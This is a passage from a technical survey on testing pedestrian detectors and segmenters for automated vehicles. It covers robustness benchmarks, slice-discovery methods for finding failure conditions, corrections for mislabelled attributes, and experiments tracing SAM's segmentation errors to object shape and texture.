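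Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, avoided artificial images. They argue that a program can hardly imitate changes in an object's pose or shape, and that the processing leaves artefacts of its own. The corruption test is still useful as a quick screen. If a detector loses most of its accuracy under mild blur, the evaluator knows to look for blur on the road, but a good score is weak evidence that the detector will work in snow.

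### Drawings, toys and objects without a class

Mao and colleagues searched the internet for phrases such as "cartoon + dog" and collected 6,782 images in six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The images show the same 80 kinds of object as COCO, so evaluators can test a COCO-trained detector on them without modifying it. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 mAP on COCO but averaged 16.4 over the six groups. It scored 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

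Detectors with higher COCO scores usually do better on COCO-O too, so Mao and colleagues subtract what the trend predicts:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

The COCO-O paper defines effective robustness as a detector's score on COCO-O minus 0.45 times its score on COCO, with the factor 0.45 fitted to 11 older detectors. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, scored 4.6 points more than the standard Faster R-CNN on COCO but only 0.7 more on COCO-O, and its effective robustness was −1.8. Among the more than 100 detectors tested, most of the older ones showed no real progress by this measure. Large models pretrained on image-text pairs did much better, which is a reason to expect smaller losses from current models than from the networks of 2019 to 2021, though only a new test can show how much smaller.

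A high score on COCO-O has both benefits and drawbacks for a self-driving vehicle. The benchmark counts "person" as the correct label for a drawing of a person, but the vehicle shouldn't brake for a person painted on the side of a van.

A segmenter that meets an object outside its list of classes has no correct answer to give. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, show one that labels a tiger as "person" with high confidence. IoU is no help here, so their benchmark requires an extra output, a score for each pixel that rates how unfamiliar it is. They test it on three sets of images:

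- Cityscapes scenes into which a program has pasted objects that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, sometimes with added fog.
- Cityscapes scenes with new objects from the internet, which the researchers planned to replace every three months so that nobody could tune a method to them.
- Real photographs of small objects lying on roads, which expose methods that only detect the traces of pasting.

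The main measures are average precision and the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. Each pasted image has about 1.8 million familiar pixels, so even a 1% false positive rate would flag about 18,000 of them, twice the area of the nearer pedestrian in the earlier IoU example. Blum and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no method they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use. They measured only whether the scores separate known from unknown pixels, which is not enough to show that an alarm would be usable on the road.

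Results also depend on which unknown objects the test contains. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), the objects in the real Fishyscapes photographs are small, lie mostly near the centre of the image and cover 0.23% of the pixels. In RoadAnomaly21, another test set, they appear anywhere in the image and cover 13.8%. A method that does well on one set may not have been tested on the difficulties of the other.

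### SAM 3 in robotic surgery

SAM 3, the 2025 version of Segment Anything, added text prompts. In *More than Segmentation*, Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it without further training on EndoVis 2017 and 2018, two public sets of robotic surgery video. They measured how well it outlined each instrument as IoU, in percent. In the video tests, they prompted the model only on the first frame, and it had to track the instrument from there.

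| Prompt | Images, 2017 | Images, 2018 | Video, 2017 | Video, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point | 77.57 | 81.14 | 73.94 | 44.00 |
| Box | 91.67 | 91.88 | 61.10 | 71.58 |
| Instrument's name | 9.09 | 15.99 | 2.11 | 17.00 |

With box prompts, SAM 3 scored higher than the earlier versions, but Dong and colleagues made the boxes from the ground truth. Each box indicated that an instrument was present, where it was and how large, and the prompt also gave its type. The 92% therefore measures only how well SAM 3 outlines an instrument. In an operating theatre, a surgeon or another model would have to supply the box, and their mistakes would add to SAM 3's.

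When prompted with a name such as "Bipolar Forceps", SAM 3 has to find the instrument itself, and it mostly failed. Its high scores with box prompts suggest that the appearance of surgical images is not the main obstacle. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of surgical knowledge and of broad enough image-text training. But they prompted with the instruments' category names, so their test can't show whether the model failed to interpret the name or to recognise the instrument. An evaluator could prompt with "metal tool" on the same frames to find out.

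Accuracy on still images may not carry over to video. With box prompts, the IoU on the 2017 set fell from 91.67 in single images to 61.10 in video. SAM 3 also did not always beat its predecessor, SAM 2, which scored higher (81.10) with one point on the 2017 images.

### Twenty-one factors for one task

Most of these tests change one thing and report one score. Smajić measured 21 factors for the same task, pedestrian detection in city traffic, using six detectors. He trained them on 56,161 computer-generated street images, then fine-tuned five of them on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes images. He scored the detectors only on people within 50 m of the car, because a car at 50 km/h needs about 40 m to stop under normal braking, and excluded people largely hidden behind another pedestrian.

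For each factor, Smajić plotted detection performance and the number of training examples against the factor's value. He accepted a factor as limiting if performance dropped and a shortage of training examples could not explain the drop. He accepted 16 of the 21 factors. The table gives his severity ratings for a selection of factors.

| Factor | Synthetic images | Real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
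| Little texture or detail in the person's box (low entropy) | High | High |
| Partly hidden person | High | High |
| Weak edges between person and background | High | High |
| Unusual proportions of the box | High | High |
| Low box height in pixels | Medium | High |
| Distance | Medium | Medium |
| Fog | High | Not recorded |
| Crowding | Medium | None |
| Wet road, time of day, type of sky | Low | Not recorded |
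| Lens flare | None | Not recorded |
| Overall image brightness | None | None |

The factors that mattered most in both datasets describe the individual person in the image, so sorting images by weather doesn't reveal them. The exception was dense fog, which cut performance by more than half. Performance fell by about 10% when the sun was near the horizon, which is relevant to the shuttle's problem. Lens flare, which also occurs when the sun is low, was rated "none", but mainly because too few images contained it. Performance was lower at three of the four flare levels.

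The ratings need some caution. Smajić judged the graphs by eye, and he had 145,518 synthetic test images but only 500 real ones, so the ratings for real images are less certain. CityPersons does not record how much of each person is hidden, so he estimated it with a formula fitted to the synthetic data. He also counts unusual box proportions as a limiting factor while attributing the drop at least partly to a lack of training examples, which fits poorly with his own definition of one. The distinction between a limiting factor and a lack of examples matters less to an evaluator than to a researcher, because the detector misses those people either way, but it determines whether more data would fix the problem.

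Segmentation masks make studies of this kind easier because a program can use a person's outline to compute how much of them is visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cityscapes masks to sort possible detection errors by fixed rules, and defines a filtered miss rate based on the resulting categories.

### When the condition is not the cause

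Smajić found that the detectors did worst under a clear sky, although the sky has little to do with finding people on the ground. He suspects that other factors vary with the sky in his images, and the same can happen in any test that sorts images by a single condition.

A changed mix of familiar objects can look exactly like an effect of light. Suppose the shuttle's segmenter misses 5% of people in light coats and 25% of people in dark coats, whatever the sun does. At noon 20% of the pedestrians wear dark coats, and in the low-sun images, filmed in winter, 80% do. The miss rates are then

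noon: 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%

low sun: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%

An evaluator who compares only these two numbers will blame the low sun and perhaps buy a better camera, which would not help. Among people in dark coats, the figure is 25% both at noon and in low sun, so the apparent effect of the sun disappears.

In a simulator, evaluators can change one factor while holding everything else fixed. In the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Sujan Gannamaneni describes moving one pedestrian around a simulated street and plotting the IoU at each position. As expected, the segmenter did better when the pedestrian was near than when it was far, but the pattern was not symmetric, so distance alone could not explain it. He warns that a low score along one feature may come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion. Testing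 every combination is impractical, because even two settings for each of Smajić's 21 factors would give more than two million combinations.

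## How do evaluators find failure conditions that nobody listed?

Smajić wrote down his 21 factors before testing any of them, and the designers of the corruption and bad-weather tests also chose their conditions in advance. But a detector can fail under a condition that nobody thought of. If no list mentions prams, the shuttle's segmenter could miss people pushing them and still do well in every test described so far.

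In slice discovery, the evaluator first runs the model on labeled test images, then searches the results for slices that have a high error rate and that a person can describe.

### Why a list of errors is not enough

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluator can get a slice with a high error rate by putting all the model's errors into it. Suppose the shuttle's segmenter missed 800 of 10,000 people in the test images. The slice "people whom the segmenter missed" has an error rate of 100%, but it doesn't help the developers decide whom to film more often, and nobody can tell whether the next pedestrian belongs to it until the segmenter has run.

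Sorting errors by size does little to reveal failure conditions that nobody listed. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined the images with the highest loss for several networks. For a network that guesses gender from a face, these were a mixture of covered faces, poor lighting, blur and bad framing. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, many had unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a slice of pizza. The largest errors may therefore reflect the annotators' odd choices rather than the model's weaknesses.

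### Searching the model's internal representation

A network's last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Images that share features the network has learned to detect tend to have similar representations. Spotlight, a method by d'Eon and colleagues, searches these representations for a region of similar images with a high average loss.

The program places a centre somewhere among the representations and gives each image the weight

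k = max(1 − τ · d², 0)

where d is the distance from the centre and τ sets how narrow the region is. With τ = 0.25, an image at the centre has weight 1, an image at distance 1 has weight 0.75, and images at distance 2 or more don't count. The program then adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. It must keep the total weight above a minimum, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst image. It starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and narrows it over 5,000 steps. To find a second region, it reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

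The minimum weight is a matter of judgement. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest regions were too selective to show a common theme and the largest included too much, so they settled on 2% for images.

In FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 faces, the first five regions the method found contained profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no access to the labels for age or race. FairFace has no label for profile views, so an evaluator who relied on the labels would have missed that group. The results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

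Spotlight doesn't describe the regions it finds. A person looks at the images and decides what they have in common, and people can get this wrong. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which experts gave inconsistent or biased explanations of such groups of images.

Domino, a method from 2022, automates the description. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts so that a picture and a matching sentence have similar representations. Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping groups, to the CLIP representations and the errors of the model under test. It then picks phrases whose CLIP representations are close to each group. Some of these phrases make no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes from earlier work. *HiBug2* attributes the problem to CLIP's representation, which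 mixes many properties of an image, so two images can be close for reasons unrelated to the task.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared these methods on dcbench, a benchmark of trained models with known weak slices. They measured precision at 10, the share of a method's ten top-ranked images that belong to the known slice. Domino scored between 36% and 53%, depending on the kind of slice, and Spotlight between 29% and 43%. Yu and colleagues' own method, which favours high-loss slices whose images are one another's nearest neighbours, scored between 47% and 61%. Even in the best case, about four in ten of the top images didn't belong to the known slice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's known slices come from existing labels, so a method gets no credit for finding a real weakness outside those labels.

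Evaluators looking for failures in an object detector need to represent objects separately, because a single representation of a whole street can't distinguish a pedestrian the detector found from one it missed. VISLIX, which researchers at Bosch helped to develop, makes one representation of each detection and another of an area around it twice as large. In one image, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. The larger crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

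VISLIX then clusters only the false and missed detections, leaving out isolated errors. A failure rate can't be computed from errors alone, so the program adds correct detections that lie close to each cluster and then computes how often the detector fails on objects of that kind. The experts can also type their own description, and the program builds a slice from it.

### Attaching attributes and searching their combinations

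The clusters above come first and their meaning second. Other methods describe every object first and then search the descriptions, so that each slice has a meaning from the start. The Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD) of Gannamaneni and colleagues works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses attributes and their possible values, ideally from the ODD, such as clothing colour with the values "bright" and "dark".
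2. CLIP compares each pedestrian's image with a description of each value and assigns the best match.
3. The program notes for each pedestrian whether the model under test was right or wrong, for example by applying an IoU threshold.
4. A search program called SliceLine computes the error rate for every value and every pair of values, and ranks the slices.

SliceLine's ranking takes size into account:

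score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (all objects − slice objects) / slice objects

Suppose there are 10,000 pedestrians and the average error is 10%. A slice of 2,000 people with a 20% error scores 0.95 for its error minus 0.20 for its size, or 0.75. A slice of 200 people with a 40% error scores 2.85 − 2.45 = 0.40, so it ranks lower even though the model fails twice as often on those people. This ranking suits developers who want to remove as many errors as possible. A safety evaluator may care more about the second slice and should look below the top of the ranking.

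Limiting the search to single attributes and pairs keeps it small. Nine attributes with two values each give 162 slices. Smajić's 21 factors with two settings each would give 882, compared with more than two million combinations of all 21.

HiBug2 searches larger combinations of conditions by dropping small slices early. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so if only eight images show a bicycle at night, the program can ignore every combination that contains "bicycle" and "night", because it requires at least ten images per slice. This shortcut doesn't work for error rates, which can rise or fall when a condition is added. Chen and colleagues report that their search was 510 times faster than trying every combination. The program then removes each slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice that contains it, since the extra condition doesn't help explain the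 errors.

An attribute search can only find failure conditions that its list of attributes can describe. If the list covers clothing colour, age and occlusion, the search can't return "pushing a pram". At best, failures to detect people pushing prams will raise the error rate for "occluded". HiBug2 tries to improve the list by showing a GPT model pairs of images from the dataset and asking how they differ. It also asks for properties of the background and of the image as a whole, which earlier lists had mostly left out. This makes the list longer, but the search is still limited to what is on it.

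### Correcting for wrong attribute labels

CLIP also makes mistakes, which hide weak slices. Suppose it sorts the shuttle's pedestrians into those with and without an umbrella. Of the people it labels "umbrella", 60% have one, and of those it labels "no umbrella", 95% don't. The segmenter misses 30% of the people labeled "umbrella" and 10% of those labeled "no umbrella".

The first group is a mixture, in which 40% of the people have no umbrella and dilute the error rate. If a is the error rate for people with umbrellas and b the rate for people without, then

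0.60a + 0.40b = 0.30

0.05a + 0.95b = 0.10

The solution is a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.08. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the general form

corrected error = (E₁ · P₂ − E₂ · (1 − P₁)) / (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

where E₁ and E₂ are the observed error rates inside and outside the labeled slice, and P₁ and P₂ are the shares of correct labels in each. For the umbrellas, this is (0.285 − 0.04) / 0.55 ≈ 0.45.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. If people with dark umbrellas are harder for both CLIP and the segmenter, the result will be inaccurate. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold. They derived extra terms to account for this but left them out of the search because estimating them takes too much human effort. To estimate P₁ and P₂, they checked 60 samples per attribute value by hand.

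### The hats

They tried the correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits in which annotators have marked 40 attributes. They tested an image classifier that should have answered "person" for every picture and did so for 94.4%. CLIP labeled the attributes, and the annotators' marks showed what the search would have found with perfect labels.

All seven of SWD's top slices involved hats. The table gives the error rates in percent.

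| Slice | Observed | Corrected | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hat, no beard | 33 | 69 | 51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 36 | 60 | 45 |
| Hat, female | 38 | 61 | 69 |
| Hat, young | 34 | 54 | 50 |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33 | 54 | 45 |
| Hat, no goatee | 33 | 53 | 46 |
| Hat, not bald | 32 | 51 | 44 |

The observed rate was too low in every row. The corrected rate was closer to the true rate in five rows, about equally far off in the first and further off in the second. The corrected rate was too high in every row except "hat, female", the slice with the worst true rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. One possible reason for the overestimates is that CLIP recognises the most conspicuous hats, which may also mislead the classifier most.

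The correction also helped by removing the slice "hat, pale skin", which ranked first without it. CLIP is poor at judging pale skin, and SWD discarded the slice because the denominator of the formula was too close to zero.

All seven rows describe the same failure mode. The classifier often labeled people in hats "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. This is arguably a quirk of its class list, which has "person" and "artifact" at the same level, rather than a failure to detect the person.

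Gannamaneni and colleagues then ran, on the same data, three methods that don't use attribute lists, and examined the top slice from each. SVM-FD draws a boundary in CLIP's representation between correct answers and errors. The overlap in the table is IoU computed over sets of images instead of pixels.

| Method | Images | Error rate | Share of all errors | Overlap with the five worst true slices |
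| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31–0.32 |
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13–0.24 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11–0.16 |

Domino's slice contained almost two thirds of all the errors, which is close to putting every error in one slice. Its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". SVM-FD described its slice as a person wearing a hat, which is correct but omits the second attribute. Spotlight's slice had by far the highest error rate, but the researchers couldn't tell from the images what set it apart.

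This comparison favours SWD, because the "true" slices are combinations of attributes on SWD's own list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that Spotlight may have found a weakness the list doesn't cover. They also don't report the overlap for SWD. CLIP put 7,393 images in "hat, female", while the true slice has 2,947, so the overlap for that slice can't be above 0.40. SWD's advantage is that a developer knows what to collect, even if its slices contain many wrong images.

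### What the search found on pedestrians

For street and railway scenes, where an error means a missed pedestrian, the researchers cropped each pedestrian from the images and discarded the smallest ones. They did this because neither CLIP nor a person can judge age from a few blurred pixels, and because size affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the ranking. The search therefore leaves out small pedestrians, whom detectors are already known to miss often.

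| Model and images | Average error | Worst slice | Corrected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100k | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 22.1% |
| SETR, a segmenter, on Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, a segmenter, on railway images | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

Some of these results are doubtful. All five of the top slices for Faster R-CNN contain "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on people who are in focus. But on BDD100k, CLIP's label "not blurry" was right only 48% of the time and its label "blurry" 71% of the time, so the formula's denominator is only 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19. As a result, the formula adds 2.7 times the gap between the two observed error rates to the observed error. If the true figure were 42% or 54% instead of 48%, the factor would be 4.5 or 1.8, and 60 samples are too few to rule out either.

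The reported error for the railway result is 100%, but the same row lists it as 46 points above an average of 64%, which would make it 110%. The formula apparently gave this impossible value, and the researchers capped it at 100%.

The Cityscapes result is better supported, since "dark skin" appears in all five top slices and the denominator is 0.50. But only 55% of the people CLIP labeled "dark skin" had dark skin. Many Cityscapes scenes are grey, and CLIP may have applied the label to people in shadow. The search can't separate skin colour from poor light, so an evaluator would have to run a separate experiment to find the cause.

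### Stating a hypothesis and testing it

Some failure conditions can't be described as a combination of attributes. "Bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify what is in front of the bicycle, and no list of attributes is likely to include "dumpster that looks like a truck". In *GH-ESD*, a method from Apple, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead write each possible failure condition as a sentence.

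The sentences come from two sources. A language model receives a description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause failures, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, also describes objects in a sample of the test images, and the language model turns features that recur in those descriptions into further hypotheses.

The vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis fits, yes or no. The program uses the model's internal scores for the two words to compute a match between 0 and 1:

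match = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

If the score is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88.

The last step is the trend test. If a condition causes errors, objects that fit it better should have more errors. The program keeps the objects with a match above 0.5 and sorts them. It then moves a window along the sorted list, fits a straight line to match and error in each window, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In the paper's examples, the test accepted the hypothesis about suitcases that won't close. It rejected the one about very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend, and it was inconclusive for cars hidden by trees because there were too few.

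Taking the steepest slope makes the test easy to pass by luck. A window may contain as few as five objects. If their matches are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the model is wrong only on the last one, that single error gives a slope of 2, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. It did about equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78, against 0.77 for the slope test.

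### A benchmark for detectors

To score such methods, Zhang and colleagues built the Grounded Error Slice Dataset (GESD) from more than 12,000 public images of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. They ran four detectors and a segmenter on the images. Three experienced researchers studied the resulting errors and wrote 42 hypotheses, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the hypotheses and correcting boxes and masks.

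For detection, about seven of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for an expert's slice belonged there. Its precision at 10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, the best of the other methods. Its lead was larger for the top 20 objects (0.66 against 0.53) and smaller for the top five (0.78 against 0.73). On segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.805, without a comparison with other methods. It found nothing for "surfboard on land".

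GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list than HiBug2. Its 102 slices covered 90% of the expert hypotheses, and 74% of the slices matched one. HiBug2's 3,666 slices covered 71% of the hypotheses, and 36% of the slices matched one. But the language model that determined the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Most of the score came from the language model's prior knowledge. Hypotheses it generated from the task description alone scored 0.62, while those drawn from the images alone scored 0.21. This helps when the failure is familiar, but it also means that GH-ESD mostly tests a list the model generated in advance. Zhang and colleagues concede that such a list may be incomplete.

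The benchmark is also cleaner than real test data, because the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the ground truth for every object outside the experts' slices. This removed the scattered errors that could make a harmless condition look dangerous, so GESD can't measure how often those errors would mislead a method.

One experiment tested whether a discovered slice could help improve a detector. Ordinary further training on images with bicycles raised the detector's mAP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to failure-prone examples, selected with the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person", raised it to 33.6. The second run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the slice may not explain the whole difference.

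### Sorting failures from deployment logs

After deployment, developers have recordings of actual failures but often no ground truth for each frame. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, sort such recordings into types. Their program takes the frames around each failure and drops those that look almost identical to their neighbours. A vision-language model then writes an explanation of what went wrong. A language model groups the explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list of failure types. It then assigns each recording to a type or marks it as an outlier.

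Gupta and colleagues checked the method on RoboFail, a set of recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts have defined eight types of failure. The program's list covered all eight types, and its assignments of recordings to types had an F1 score of 86%. Its individual explanations were less reliable, matching the experts' in 76% of the simulated recordings and 57% of those from a real robot, as judged by a language model. The researchers acknowledge that a plausible but wrong explanation can put a recording in the wrong group.

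Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot that steers through offices by camera. The failure types it found included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and narrow gaps, and several matched failures that other researchers had identified by hand. Gupta's team then collected 40,000 extra training samples in places like these, and the share of runs that ended in failure fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. This is better evidence for the method than the match with failures found by hand, because it shows that the robot needed more training in the places the method identified.

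A third test of the method, on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, was less relevant to perception because people were driving the cars. Crash types such as rear-end collisions therefore describe how human drivers crash.

Evaluators can't calculate failure rates from failure logs alone. If 30% of a robot's collisions involve thin objects, the robot may handle thin objects poorly, or the building may contain many of them. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know how often the robot passed a thin object without hitting it.

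### Slices that appear by chance

When evaluators search many slices, some will look weak by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people under all conditions, so no slice is actually weak. In most experiments, Gannamaneni and colleagues counted a slice as weak only if its error was at least 1.5 times the average, or 15% here. A slice of 100 people reaches 15% by chance about 7% of the time, so if all 162 slices had 100 people, about 12 would look weak. A slice of 1,000 people would almost never reach 15%.

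HiBug2 accepts slices as small as ten images. The same detector, which misses one person in ten on average, would by chance miss at least two out of ten in 26% of such slices. SliceLine's score reduces the problem by penalising small slices, but it doesn't calculate how likely each result is to be due to chance.

One statistical remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each slice, the evaluator computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the slice were not weak. The evaluator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 102 hypotheses and a target of at most 5% false findings, the limit is about 0.05% for the smallest p-value and 0.5% for the tenth smallest. Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation version of their test remained stable under this procedure, though they used a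 benchmark without scattered errors.

A simpler remedy is to split the test images at random, search one half for weak slices, and measure the reported slices again on the other half. Of the 12 false slices in the example, about one would look weak again if the other half also had 100 people per slice. The second measurement also gives a less biased error rate for the real slices, because the search tends to pick slices that happened to look worst. Splitting works least well for rare conditions, where a slice of 20 people becomes two slices of about ten.

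## How can a failure be traced to a cause that people can inspect?

An evaluator can use slice discovery to find where a model's errors concentrate, but not what causes them. Suppose the shuttle's segmenter misses many people with umbrellas. The umbrella may hide the head, its fabric may match the wall behind it, or the camera crew may have filmed most umbrellas in heavy rain. Each cause needs a different repair. To tell which cause is responsible, the evaluator has to express each one as a property that someone can measure and change.

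The most detailed example concerns promptable segmenters. In *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024), Zhang (not the Zhang of GH-ESD), Konz and colleagues tested SAM, its successor SAM 2, and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM adapted for thin structures. All three do badly on objects with dense branches, such as blood vessels, and on objects that look like their surroundings.

Branching alone doesn't explain the first weakness. SAM's average IoU is about 0.2 on roads in satellite images but only about 0.05 on the blood vessels of the retina, although both form networks. The vessels are thinner, but thickness can't be the main cause. When the Duke researchers reduced each network to its centre lines and redrew every line 9 pixels wide, denser networks still got lower IoU. The researchers then needed a way to measure how dense a network is.

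### Measuring how tree-like a shape is

Their main measure is the Contour Pixel Rate (CPR), the share of an object's pixels that lie on its edge:

CPR = contour pixels / all pixels of the object

In the simplest version, a contour pixel is an object pixel with background directly above, below, left or right of it. A solid 10-by-10 square has 100 pixels, of which the inner 8 by 8 touch no background. The other 36 are contour pixels, so its CPR is 0.36. A line one pixel wide and 100 pixels long also has 100 pixels, but all of them touch background, so its CPR is 1.0.

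CPR should matter because SAM's image encoder, or backbone, cuts the image into square patches. Many patches of a solid object lie entirely inside it and show what it looks like, but in a dense network of branches, almost every patch contains edges. The researchers suspect that SAM then treats the network as the texture of a larger, simpler object. This fits the errors they saw, in which SAM filled the gaps between the branches.

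In their main experiments, the researchers counted every pixel less than five steps from the background instead of using the simplest version of CPR. This raises the CPR of the 10 by 10 square from 0.36 to 0.96, while a 100 by 100 square gets 0.15. CPR therefore depends on size as well as shape, and a pebble can score as high as a tree. When the researchers shrank or enlarged objects from the same photographs, the smaller versions usually had higher CPR and lower IoU. They attribute this to small objects covering fewer patches, but it also means that a high CPR in a real photograph may indicate only that the object is small.

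The other measure, the difference of Gini impurity deviation (DoGD), compares how patchy a mask looks through a small window and through a large one. If a share p of the pixels in a window belongs to the object, then

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is 0 when the window contains only object or only background, and 0.5 when it contains equal amounts of both. A program slides the window over the whole mask and computes the standard deviation σ of the results. It does this with windows 127 and 3 pixels wide:

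DoGD = σ(127) − σ(3)

In one example of a dense network, half of the small windows lie on a branch that covers three of their nine pixels, and the other half lie in gaps. Their Gini values are 0.44 and 0, so σ(3) is 0.22. Each large window covers many branches and gaps, so the Gini value is near 0.28 everywhere, σ(127) is near 0, and DoGD is about −0.22. A large solid object has a positive DoGD because nearly all its small windows are uniform and its large ones vary. Tree-like objects therefore have low DoGD. The paper states the opposite at one point, but its formula and results agree with this example.

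DoGD is the less dependable of the two. Its rank correlation with SAM's IoU on photographs of fences ranged from 0.85 to −0.65, depending on the window sizes.

### Measuring how well an object stands out

The Duke researchers defined a score called textural separability for objects that resemble their surroundings. They pass the image through the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, because that layer responds mainly to edges and textures. Then they train a simple classifier to distinguish features inside the object from those in a narrow band just outside it, and use its accuracy on held-out pixels as the score. A white swan on dark water should score close to 1, and a moth on bark much lower.

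The published procedure doesn't balance the two groups, so the score depends on the object's size. If the object is 100 by 100 feature cells, the band around it has about 2,060 cells, so a classifier that always answers "object" is right 83% of the time. For an object of 20 by 20 cells, always giving the same answer is right at most 53% of the time. Anyone using the measure to compare a distant pedestrian with a near one should balance the groups first.

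### Changing shape and texture on purpose

For the shape experiment, the researchers cut connected pieces out of masks of retinal vessels and satellite roads. They scaled each piece to fit a box of 512 by 512 pixels, which removed most of the effect of size, and filled the object and the background with two randomly chosen textures. They made seven images per shape and combined the seven predictions by a vote at each pixel, so that no single pair of textures would determine the result.

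The researchers gave the segmenters a tight box around the object. SAM produces several candidate masks for a prompt, and the researchers always kept the one that best matched the ground truth. A vague prompt or an unlucky choice of mask therefore can't explain the resulting errors.

They measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the object with the higher CPR always has the lower IoU. The correlation averaged −0.92 across six models (two sizes each of SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM). The average correlation between DoGD and IoU was 0.84. Despite its special training, HQ-SAM did as badly as the others on CPR, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.95 for its two sizes.

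The texture experiment started from 484 objects in PASCAL VOC that each filled 5% to 25% of their photograph. An image generator removed each object and filled in the background, so the researchers could put the object back in a modified form. They made three versions of each picture, with the original object, a strongly warped object, or a mix of the two. Then they applied style transfer, which repaints a picture in the texture of another, at eight strengths. Stronger repainting made the textures of the object and background more alike.

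As the strength rose, separability and SAM's IoU both fell. The experiment changed the suspected cause in steps while keeping the objects and scenes the same, which is much better evidence than a correlation across different photographs. SAM also did best on the warped objects and worst on the originals. The researchers think the warping added contrast at the edges, which would again mean that SAM relies on texture.

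But style transfer changes more than separability. At the strongest setting, the program weighted the new texture 4,000 times as heavily as the original content, so fine detail and sharp edges probably disappeared too. The researchers tested only models from the SAM family on these images. Testing a specialised segmenter or a person on the same images would make it clearer how much of the drop came from SAM's reliance on texture and how much from the images becoming harder for anyone to segment.

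### Real photographs and grouped objects

The researchers used four datasets of real images. DIS5K has very detailed masks of intricate objects, and MOSE has video of cluttered scenes. iShape covers six kinds of irregular object, including fences and wires, and Plittersdorf has camera-trap footage of deer, often in poor light. The prompts were generous, with a box and up to 15 points marking the object and background.

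Higher CPR was still associated with lower IoU. The average rank correlation was −0.66 across all eight sets, and −0.79 excluding iShape's antennas and wires, where it was only −0.30 and −0.22. The researchers attribute these weaker correlations to the narrow range of CPR within each of those two classes. Separability had an average correlation with IoU of 0.65, ranging from 0.32 on the deer to 0.86 on fences.

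These figures describe groups of objects. To reduce noise, the researchers merged five objects (20 on MOSE) with similar IoU and similar scores on the measure into one data point, and used the averages. Averaging can make a loose relationship look tight. If single objects have a correlation r, and someone sorts them by CPR and averages them in groups of n, the correlation becomes roughly

r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / n)

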